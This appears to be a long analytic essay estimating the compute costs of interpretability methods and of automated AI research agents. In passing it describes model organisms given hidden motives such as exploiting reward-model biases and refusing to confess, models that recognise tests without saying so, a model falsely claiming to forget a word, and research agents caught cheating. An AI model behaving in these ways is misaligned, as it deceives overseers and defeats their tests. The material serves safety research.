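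Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Training one of the same size for the 70-billion-parameter model would take 9.7e23 FLOP by the formula, or 680,000 H100-hours. That is nearly as much compute as one of the near-frontier training runs that skeptics of a software-driven explosion have in mind. Once the transcoder is trained, tracing 1,000 prompts takes about 75 H100-hours.

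Cross-layer transcoders may still be worth the extra compute. Ameisen and colleagues found that they did as well as or better than single-layer ones with the same total compute, because they needed far fewer features to reach the same performance. But compute still limits where researchers use them. McDougall and colleagues trained complete cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger models, they trained a related network, a crosscoder, on only four layers.

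### The price for a frontier model

In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. It covered one site, five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the exact compute is unknown, but a hypothetical model with a width of 16,384 gives a rough idea. Training an SAE of the same size on it takes

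12 × 16,384 × 16 million × 40 billion ≈ 1.3e23 FLOP

or about 88,000 H100-hours. This is 2,800 times the price of the Gemma Scope SAE. The dictionary is 122 times as large, the amount of text is 5 times as large, and the activations are 4.6 times as wide. The main reason for the higher price is therefore the larger dictionary, which the researchers chose, and not the size of the language model.

Gemma Scope covers three sites in each layer of smaller models. Doing the same for a 100-layer model would take 300 of these SAEs. Training them would use about 3.8e25 FLOP, or 38% of a 1e26 FLOP frontier training run, and would cost about $79 million at $3 per H100-hour.

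The table compares the training costs. Apart from the first row and the Gemma Scope total, the figures exclude the forward passes that produce the activations.

| What researchers train | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Six small SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | 1.6e18 | 1.1 |
| One Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 9B | 4.5e19 | 32 |
| Cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B | 3.8e20 | 270 |
| Cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B | 6.9e21 | 4,800 |
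| All of Gemma Scope | 6.3e22 | 44,000 |
| One 16-million-feature SAE on the hypothetical frontier model | 1.3e23 | 88,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder on the 70-billion-parameter model | 9.7e23 | 680,000 |
| 300 SAEs on the hypothetical frontier model | 3.8e25 | 26 million |

Even 16 million features leave out much of what a model represents. To measure how much, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the site with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider the first measure more informative, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a bad reconstruction scores well by comparison.

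Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. They thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. The commenter quoted earlier cited this claim against the idea that safety research needs little compute. The claim was a judgment rather than a measurement, because Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features exist.

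The way SAE training scales makes the judgment plausible. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but the SAE also has to be trained on enough examples of them. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens appears only about 40 times in 40 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a GPT-4 SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grows roughly as m^1.65. Ten times the features takes about 45 times the compute, and a hundred times the features takes about 2,000 times.

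For the hypothetical model, this extrapolation gives 2.5e26 FLOP for an SAE with 1.6 billion features at a single site, more than the 1e26 FLOP training run. The estimate is crude and probably too low. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to finish training the 16-million-feature SAE, so the starting point is too low. They also note that the number of tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of features, because there would eventually be almost no examples of each feature. They found, too, that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

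### How much better methods can save

Most of the multiplications in these estimates are unnecessary. If only 100 of 16 million features are active for a token, programs called sparse kernels can skip the decoder's calculations for the rest. Gao and colleagues calculate that sparse kernels reduce the compute for an SAE by up to a factor of six. The encoder still has to compute a score for every feature to determine which are active, and that step is a sixth of the original total. A sixfold reduction would lower the compute for the 300 frontier SAEs to 6.3e24 FLOP, or 4.4 million H100-hours.

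Sparse kernels could save more compute for cross-layer transcoders because so much of it goes to decoders. Ameisen and colleagues, who had not yet used these kernels, estimate that they could cut compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the full reduction would be a factor of 40, from 680,000 H100-hours to about 17,000. McDougall and colleagues used a version of these kernels and found that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

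These are upper limits, because chips are much better at large, regular calculations than at picking out scattered numbers. In tests by Draye and colleagues, skipping inactive features was faster only when fewer than about 20 features were active in a dictionary 8 times as wide as the activations, or fewer than about 100 in one 32 times as wide. The saving is therefore greatest for large dictionaries, which also take the most compute to train. With sparse kernels, communication between chips becomes the next obstacle. Neither sparse kernels nor stored activations reduce the number of examples needed to learn a rare feature.

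Researchers can also get more useful features from the same compute. In the 34-million-feature SAE of Templeton and colleagues, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a second loss term that revives dead features, which increased compute by about 10%. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead, so it had more live features than the SAE twice its size. The two SAEs describe different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that improvements to training can matter as much as faster code.

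Starting from existing SAEs also saves compute. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the base versions of Gemma 3, then adapted them to the chat versions with further training on conversations. They also built their multi-layer networks from single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many duplicate features, so they went through the layers in order and skipped features that closely matched one they had already chosen. Many of the features changed little during the remaining training, which suggests that they had mostly been learned during the single-layer training.

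Researchers also have to find out what the features mean. Under the same assumption of 5,000 tokens per feature on a 100-billion-parameter model, labeling all 16 million features takes 1.6e22 FLOP, or 11,000 H100-hours. That is about an eighth of the 88,000 hours needed to train the SAE without sparse kernels, but about three-quarters of the 15,000 hours needed with them. Researchers can avoid most of this compute by labeling only the features that come up in a study.

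### Sharing one suite among many studies

The cost of training an SAE suite is a poor estimate of the cost of one study that uses it. Templeton and colleagues describe SAE training as a one-time cost that yields millions of features. Finding the relevant features for a new question then usually takes only one or a few prompts, whereas a linear probe needs new labeled examples for each concept. Ameisen and colleagues make the same argument for cross-layer transcoders. Researchers who could not afford to train their own SAEs can use published suites. Chanin, for example, measured random variation in benchmark scores on an SAE from Gemma Scope.

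If 200 studies use Gemma Scope, each study's share of the training compute is 220 H100-hours, similar to the total compute of a typical published project on a fixed model. If only 10 studies use it, each share is 4,400 H100-hours, or about $13,000. For a project that takes one person a month at Anthropic's staff costs, the larger share would raise compute from less than 1% of the total cost to about 12%.

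A frontier suite needs many more users to bring compute per study down to the same level. Even with the full saving from sparse kernels, training SAEs at all 300 sites takes 4.4 million H100-hours, or 8,800 for each of 500 studies. That is about the same as the 9,100 hours for testing one pretraining idea, so interpretability would lose its compute advantage. A single SAE at a well-chosen site is much easier to justify. With sparse kernels, it takes about 15,000 H100-hours, or 150 for each of 100 studies.

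The longer researchers remain interested in a model, the more studies can share its suite of SAEs. An SAE trained on one model generally does not work on another, because independently trained models represent the same concepts with different activation patterns. Google DeepMind therefore had to train new SAEs for Gemma 3 even though it already had more than 2,000 for Gemma 2. Adapting old SAEs is much more promising when a company trains an existing model further, as with the chat versions of Gemma, than when it trains a new one from scratch.

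Automation can speed up both interpretability studies and the release of new models. If AI researchers complete ten times as many studies before a model becomes obsolete, the compute used to train the suite, divided among those studies, falls to a tenth as much per study. Abundant labor then makes better use of a fixed amount of compute, much as Davidson expects in AI research generally. But if automation also makes companies replace their models ten times as often, the number of studies per suite stays the same and the field needs ten times as many suites a year, so its compute has to grow in proportion to its labor. Interpretability researchers can avoid this only by studying older models or by doing without a new suite for each release.

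### Whether researchers need every feature

The largest estimates apply to a complete dictionary, but many questions need only a small part of one. For example, to find out why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher needs only the features that were active on that prompt and affected the answer.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it cannot erase text it has already read. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they strengthened it, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They found this feature in the smallest of their three SAEs, and they point out that they would not have thought to look for it. SAEs have an advantage over probes here, because a probe can only test for a concept that someone has already proposed.

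An incomplete dictionary is a more serious problem for someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal or other dangerous property. If the SAE has no feature for deception in some unusual setting, finding no active deception feature proves little. A small dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts, and the circumstances in which a model would misbehave may also be rare. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs leave out, and how much it matters, among the open problems for users of their suite. Until someone solves this problem, nobody can say how large a dictionary a safety test would need.

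A complete dictionary might not be enough for that purpose either. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature related to deception may be active because the model is processing text about lies, not because it is lying. They also expect much of the computation in attention to remain unexplained. Training SAEs with more compute would not by itself remove these obstacles.

Simpler methods have done well on practical tasks in several 2025 comparisons that Chanin summarizes. In one, ordinary probes trained directly on activations classified text better than probes that used SAE features, even when labeled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another, SAE features were worse for steering than simple prompts or vectors computed from average activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-related task and announced that it was making SAE research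 a lower priority. These results conflict with those of Templeton and colleagues, who found that vectors made from the same few examples they had used to find features usually failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. That team tried only a handful of cases with very few examples, so SAEs may be most useful when a researcher has little data or does not yet know what to look for.

Google DeepMind still trained Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite so far. McDougall and colleagues say they are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behavior, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". For a task with a known target, such as detecting dangerous requests, a probe that takes about one H100-hour is the natural first choice. Researchers could then reserve SAEs and transcoders for questions that simpler methods can't answer.

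## Interpretability experiments that need other kinds of training

Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder uses a language model's activations but doesn't change the model. Other interpretability experiments train the language model itself, or backpropagate through it at every step to train something else.

The compute needed for training depends largely on the amount of text. By the 6 FLOP rule, pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 410,000 H100-hours. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small, specialized set of text, takes about 0.3 H100-hours per million tokens for the same model. Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added alongside them. LoRA mainly saves memory. It cuts compute by a third at most, because gradients still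 have to pass through the whole model.

Passing gradients through a language model adds compute even when the model is frozen. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders that capture what changed when an ordinary model became a reasoning model. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, training the transcoders takes 1.5e19 FLOP, or 11 H100-hours, if they are trained only to match activations, and about three times as much if gradients also pass through the frozen models.

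### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has been trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) save activations from the model under study and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens, just after its second layer. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text is positive. The oracle needs training because an unmodified model has not been trained to take activations from a later layer as input.

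Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. In some examples it answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, in others it made a yes-or-no classification, and in the rest it predicted nearby text. Training took 10 H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 90 H200-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. The Llama training time is about 0.02% of the 410,000 hours above.

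One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Improving the oracles takes little compute too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested each design change by training again on 50 million tokens, often from three random starting points. Three such runs would have taken about 23 H100-hours, or $70, if they were as efficient as the original ones. Together, the changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, with the largest single gain coming from a better set of training questions, but the researchers call the improvement in capability marginal. The oracles often invent details, and the AI judges that grade open-ended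 answers are noisy, so an automated researcher would have the same trouble comparing results as with small SAEs.

A later method does not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other, cut off at the layer under study, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

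The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, not counting an initial round of ordinary fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the training may take too much compute to be practical for frontier models, though Anthropic trained such a system for Claude Opus 4.6.

Using the system also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, describing the activation at every token of a 100,000-token agent transcript would take about 5 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or 20 at 10%. By comparison, running the model over the transcript once takes less than a minute.

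### Models with a known hidden trait

A fluent description of an activation may be wrong, and for an ordinary model, researchers have no known correct answer to check it against. They therefore train a model to have a particular trait, often one it conceals, and test whether an interpretability method can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

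Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret motive was to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers during training. The motive led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents using the autoencoders identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

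Most test models need only fine-tuning. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) fine-tuned 80 versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. If each run used 10 million tokens (assumed here for illustration), all 80 would take about 7 H100-hours.

But researchers need more than one test model per trait, because the way they implant a trait affects how easily their tools find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same trait equally strongly but learned it in different ways. Activation oracles did much better on some of these models than on others, and the pattern varied with the trait, tool and model design. Wang and colleagues found that some of the original car-buying models had become worse at ordinary conversation. When retraining restored more of a model's general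 ability, one simple method of reading its activations tended to recover the hidden rule better.

Researchers can respond by training more variants. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have different hidden behaviors and were trained in different ways, including training not to confess. Wang and colleagues also suggest moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the original ones, which needs no further training. This weakens the trait somewhat but keeps the model more natural.

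A harder problem is that a trait added at the end of training may not resemble one that formed naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that works on implanted behaviors will also work on natural ones. Fine-tuning more models in the same way can't settle that. A more realistic test might implant the trait during pretraining, but each test model could then take as much compute as a pretraining run.

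Researchers can at least choose traits that matter in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about models that recognize a test without saying so. The researchers gave an activation oracle activations from three depths of their test model and asked the oracle whether the test model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. They tried the two options in both orders, in case the oracle was biased toward the last one.

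### Splitting a model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition takes apart the weights of a model instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations, v, and writes one direction, u, to the output. A matrix can be split in endless ways, so the training looks for pieces of which only a few matter for any given token. A second network examines the model's activations and gives each piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by

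m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can take any value from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, and if the rating is right, the model's output should barely change. The procedure tries random values of r, and also searches for the values that do the most damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out that search, the resulting pieces looked sound under random removal, but some combinations of removals made the output worse than chance.

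Damage from a removal shows only in the model's final output, so every training step needs gradients through the whole model. Training the original model on 52 billion tokens took about 15 H100-hours by the 6 FLOP rule. The decomposition used only 13 billion tokens, but the second network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model. Training that network alone took about 30 H100-hours. Each step also runs the decomposed model forward and backward four times, which by a rough count adds another 30 H100-hours. The total is around 60 H100-hours, or four times the compute used to train the original model.

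Sixty H100-hours cost only $180, but the paper lists ten more decompositions, which tested other random starting points, numbers of pieces and training rules. If each took about as long, all eleven used about 650 H100-hours, not counting failed runs. The decomposition also has to be retuned for each new model.

The larger worry is how the compute needed grows with model size. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the approach, estimated that in the worst case compute would grow roughly with the square of the number of parameters, since each piece could be as large as the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called that first method impractical because it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to settings, and they proposed one that needs less compute. The 2026 version builds on theirs. If it still took four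 times the compute of pretraining at the frontier, decomposing a model pretrained with 1e26 FLOP would take 4e26 FLOP. Nobody has tried this, so the ratio could be much lower or higher.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) avoids most of this compute by requiring the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix instead of the output of the whole model. The paper decomposes a single matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using 2 billion tokens. By the FLOP rules, that takes less than 30 H100-hours, mostly to run Qwen.

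They then gave an AI judge four texts on which one piece was active and one text from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 57% of the time for their method and 22% for that of Bushnaq and colleagues, compared with 20% for guessing. They ran this comparison on their own method, and the older one needs careful tuning. Their method uses less compute but may also give a weaker result, because it drops the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on that requirement to combine explanations of single answers into an account of the whole model.

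### One researcher's estimate of the speedup

In June 2025, Dan Braun, who worked on these methods, estimated how much AI tools could speed them up in his LessWrong post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. He had previously thought a tenfold speedup of safety research would require AI capable enough to be very dangerous, but he changed his mind after considering how his team spent its time.

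Most of it went into a loop in which the team tried a method on toy models with a sweep of settings, studied the charts, and then ran another sweep or changed the training procedure. The team had more than 20 possible changes to test, and a single sweep covering them all would have taken too long to run and too long for people to interpret. Braun pictured many agents each repeating the loop a few times, while people reviewed the best results and chose the next direction. He expected 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, to make the work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. He thought the agents of the time could not design good new training procedures, but that somewhat better agents might make the work 10 times as fast.

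Two months later, Braun lowered his estimate of the speedup to 1.5 to 2 times, after his team had moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps had previously finished in under an hour, but jobs now took more than three. The measures of success were also less clear, and more of the work was thinking hard about which variant to try. Braun stood by the original estimate for the earlier work. The new estimate was no higher than the speedup he thought he had already seen in the month or two before the first post.

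The longer the runs take, the less agents can speed up the research loop. Suppose each pass through the loop takes one hour of computing and four hours of human work. Agents that did the human work instantly would make the loop five times as fast. If the computing took three hours instead, they would make it only about 2.3 times as fast.

Braun's revision is useful because the researcher, the project and the assumed tools stayed the same while the experiments changed. It shows that interpretability research can lose much of its expected speedup when it moves to more realistic models. It can't show how much of the loss came from compute, because the runs got longer and the results got harder to judge at the same time. Chips weren't necessarily too expensive, since a three-hour job on eight H100s costs $72. Buying more chips lets a team run more jobs at once but may not make each job much shorter.

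Both figures are also one person's guesses about the tools of 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. A commenter doubted even the first estimate, arguing that better infrastructure and smarter search would help more than giving agents the tedious work. That objection is weaker now that agents can build much of the infrastructure.

### How structure forms during training

Some researchers want to know when and why a model acquires an internal mechanism, such as one for continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They can study this with little compute by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Running 10 million tokens through 100 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 H100-hours. Pythia, a suite of language models, includes many public checkpoints for this purpose.

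Checkpoints show when a mechanism appears, but to find out what caused it, researchers have to change the data or the training procedure and train again. Testing five versions of the training data with three random initializations each takes 15 runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, those runs take about 1,300 H100-hours in total for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 63,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

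Some experiments need only a short retraining run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to form a hypothesis, which led them to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. If such examples enter only during fine-tuning, researchers can test their effect by repeating that stage without them. If the behavior was learned in pretraining, the same test requires retraining the model from scratch.

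### Models built to be interpretable

Researchers can design a model to be easier to understand, rather than analyze an ordinary one. Cao and colleagues give the example of weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each part of the model connects to only a few others.

A new model design usually needs a training run from scratch, plus an ordinary model for comparison. Researchers also have to measure how much capability the design loses. If the design needs ten times the compute to match an ordinary model, a 1-billion-parameter comparison takes about 950 H100-hours instead of 170. If the goal is to replace the models that companies sell, researchers also have to show that the design still works at large scale, which takes the same kind of confirming runs that capabilities researchers need when they test a change to pretraining.

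### Telling the cases apart

The table compares the prices. The last two rows assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| Work | Training involved | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle for Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 10 |
| Activation oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | Fine-tuning | 90 (on H200s) |
| Natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B | Reinforcement learning on two copies | 576, plus a first round of fine-tuning |
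| Decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model | Gradients through the whole model | About 60 |
| Causes of a mechanism, 1 billion parameters | 15 full training runs | 1,300 |
| Causes of a mechanism, 7 billion parameters | 15 full training runs | 63,000 |

The compute an experiment needs depends on whether it studies one finished model or how models change when people train them differently. To find out whether a model represents that it is being tested, researchers can run the finished model, and they need to build a tool such as an oracle only once. To find out whether it would still do so if its pretraining text had never mentioned AI safety tests, they need to train new models. That takes the compute of one training run multiplied by the number of versions and random starting points. If fine-tuning can make the change, each version may take less than a thousandth of the compute of a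 pretraining run.

Parameter decomposition is an exception, since it studies one finished model but can take more compute than training that model did. Conversely, an experiment that needs several versions of a model can take little compute if someone else has already trained them. The hypothetical pretraining project produced 68 models with different recipes, settings and sizes. If the laboratory kept them, an interpretability researcher could collect activations on 10 million tokens from every one of them in less than half an H100-hour.

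## How to count the compute that automated researchers use themselves

The figures so far cover only experiments. Automated researchers also need chips to design the experiments, write the code and read the results. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between experiments and researchers, and in a field where experiments use very little compute, the researchers may need most of the chips.

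### How models of AI progress treat researcher inference

Whitfill and Wu add AI researchers to human ones with the formula

L = H + A × K_inf / c

Here L is total cognitive labor, H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available to run AI, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. If a laboratory sets aside 10,000 chips and each AI researcher uses half a chip, it has 20,000 AI researchers. Experiment compute is a separate input. Whitfill and Wu hold both amounts of compute fixed, so their model does not cover moving chips from one use to the other.

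Tadepalli models the labor side in more detail and leaves experiments out. In the October 2026 model, research consists of many tasks. More capable AI can do a larger share of them, and more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. The tasks that still need people limit research if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

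Progress sustains itself only if improvements in both efficiency and capability keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which requires a return to research effort above 1 for each. Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. So even if experiments never limit progress, the compute needed to run AI researchers may prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

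Neither model shows how to divide chips between researchers and experiments, but the production function gives a simple rule. Suppose AI does all the cognitive labor and the elasticity of substitution is 1. If a fraction s of the chips runs researchers and the rest run experiments, research speed is proportional to

(1 − s)^a × s^(1 − a)

This is highest when s = 1 − a. With a compute share of 0.45 to 0.75, which is reasonable for capabilities research, the laboratory should use 25% to 55% of its research chips to run researchers. In a field with a compute share of 0.1, it should use 90%.

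AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Researchers would then get 13% to 22% of the combined total, which fits the rule only if the compute share is about 0.8 to 0.9. If compute and labor are complements, the best split also shifts toward experiments as agents need less compute to run. At r = −0.2, a tenfold fall in the compute needed to run agents lowers the best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips by about a third.

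A field whose experiments need little compute therefore still depends on chips, mainly to run its AI researchers. But it gains more than other fields when each researcher takes less compute to run. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of AI researchers per chip makes research 1.9 times as fast if the compute share is 0.1, and 1.3 times as fast if it is 0.6.

### What research agents cost

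Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report the cost of inference separately. They gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce problems such as deception. To test each idea, an agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200. Inference cost about $4 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

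If all five agents worked for 48 hours, their inference cost $960. Training models for a typical 150 ideas took 75 H200-hours, or $225 at $3 per hour. Inference was therefore about 81% of the combined cost, even though every experiment trained a model. These figures leave out the agents that reviewed the literature, the monitors that checked the code, and the scoring of the trained models.

The costs in most other reports are harder to break down. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes the earlier project on weak supervision, reports $22 per agent-hour for tokens and model training combined. If those agents also used $4 of inference an hour, training accounted for more than four-fifths of the cost. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover published findings, reports total API costs of $2.21 for OpenAI's Codex and $12.67 for Claude Code, which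 scored somewhat higher. Codex was cheaper mainly because it took fewer steps and used fewer tokens.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives a much higher figure for a frontier laboratory. Parekh puts one 36-hour research run at 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices, or $35 an hour. This is almost nine times the hourly cost that Chen and colleagues report. Parekh's figure is an illustration, not taken from a company's accounts, but hourly costs should vary somewhat because an agent uses no tokens while it waits for an experiment to finish. In Chen and colleagues' study, training alone took about 75 of the 240 agent-hours. An agent whose experiments finish in seconds waits less, so its inference may cost more per hour.

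Linear probes for every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model need one H100-hour, which costs $3. Inference for an agent working a full day costs $96 at $4 an hour, or $833 at Parekh's rate, enough to pay for 32 to 278 such experiments. If the agent runs ten of them during the day, inference is 76% to 97% of the total cost.

An agent may need about as many tokens to set up an experiment that runs for a minute as one that runs for a week, so inference makes up a smaller share of the total cost as experiments become more expensive. Chen and colleagues' agents used about $6.40 of inference per idea tested. The table applies that amount to experiments priced earlier, counting it once for each of the 68 training runs in the pretraining project.

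| Work | Experiment compute | Agent inference | Inference as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, 1,000 prompts | $0.09 | $6.40 | 99% |
| Probes on every layer, 10 million tokens | $3 | $6.40 | 68% |
| Exact activation patching, 1,000 prompts | $60 to $240 | $6.40 | 3% to 10% |
| Testing one pretraining idea | $27,300 | $435 | 1.6% |

The two costs are equal when an experiment takes about two H100-hours. Many experiments on fixed models take less than that, but exact patching and most SAE suites take far more.

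Cheap experiments also let an agent work for long periods without supervision. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a researcher who left Claude running overnight on a synthetic SAE benchmark, where it raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95. At $4 to $35 an hour, a 12-hour run costs $48 to $420, enough to train dozens or hundreds of the one-dollar SAEs described earlier.

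### Why token prices overstate the compute

Outside researchers pay list prices for tokens, but a laboratory that runs its own model pays only for the chips. Parekh's figure implies about 21 million tokens a day. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, processing those tokens takes 4.1e18 FLOP, or about 3 H100-hours at 40% utilization and 12 at 10%. At $3 an hour, the chip time costs $9 to $35, compared with $833 at list prices.

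This changes the comparison with the one-hour experiments. If the agent runs ten a day, its own inference takes between 22% and 54% of the chip-hours. Companies don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, so the true share could be considerably higher. But a laboratory may need similar amounts of compute for inference and experiments in a project where an academic group would spend nearly all its money on tokens.

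Token counts can also be misleading, because agents reread the same text many times. In one run described in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 tried 46 candidate models. It processed 0.8 million tokens of new text and reread 34.8 million from a cache, which stores earlier calculations so the model doesn't have to repeat them. AI companies charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens, so the rereading cost about as much as 3.5 million new tokens. Testing the candidates with a language model used another 2.8 million tokens. In total, the run used 38.4 million tokens but cost about as much as 7 million new ones.

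Laboratories are also getting more agent work from each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### The inference that interpretability needs for its own methods

Interpretability researchers also use language models as tools, most often to label features. In 2023 they began using language models to describe what individual neurons respond to, and they later did the same for SAE features.

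Writing and scoring labels for all 16 million features of the frontier SAE takes about 11,000 H100-hours, as estimated earlier, which costs $33,000. A group without its own chips would pay $160,000 for the 80 billion tokens, at an assumed $2 per million. Tadepalli's central estimate is that inference becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance. At that rate, labels of the same quality would have taken about 16 times as much compute in late 2023, or more than $500,000 at today's chip prices. The estimates behind that rate vary widely, so the 2023 figures are rough.

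Scoring only a sample of the labels saves some of this compute. Chanin scored labels for one SAE five times with different random samples, and the results typically varied by only 0.5%. A sample is therefore enough to estimate the labels' average quality, but it does not show which unscored labels are wrong.

Having an agent investigate each feature takes much more compute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that investigates each component of a model with a simpler system in which Claude Opus 4.1 writes a description in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results. If an agent needs 200,000 tokens per feature, investigating all 16 million features takes about 450,000 H100-hours. That is roughly five times the compute for training the SAE without sparse kernels, so researchers would have to reserve agents for the features that matter most.

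Agents can also search for a feature without labeling the whole dictionary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. The agents wrote up to 64 test texts at a time and saw which features responded. If each text has 100 tokens, running 64 of them through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 0.3 seconds on an H100. If the agent processes 5,000 new tokens on a 100-billion-parameter model to write the texts and interpret the results, it uses almost nine times as much compute as running the texts, so its inference would cost more than the experiment even without the markup in token prices.

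The best agent scored 66, compared with 86 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond only to the right concept, but their features were about half as effective at steering the model, and they often misread their own measurements. Agent search could replace labels for some purposes, but it isn't yet a substitute for expert judgment.

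Reading transcripts is another large use of inference. Chen and colleagues used a language model to scan the transcripts of 1,601 research attempts for cheating. The transcripts were too long to read at once, so the model read them in pieces. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious transcript in full and confirmed 39 cases.

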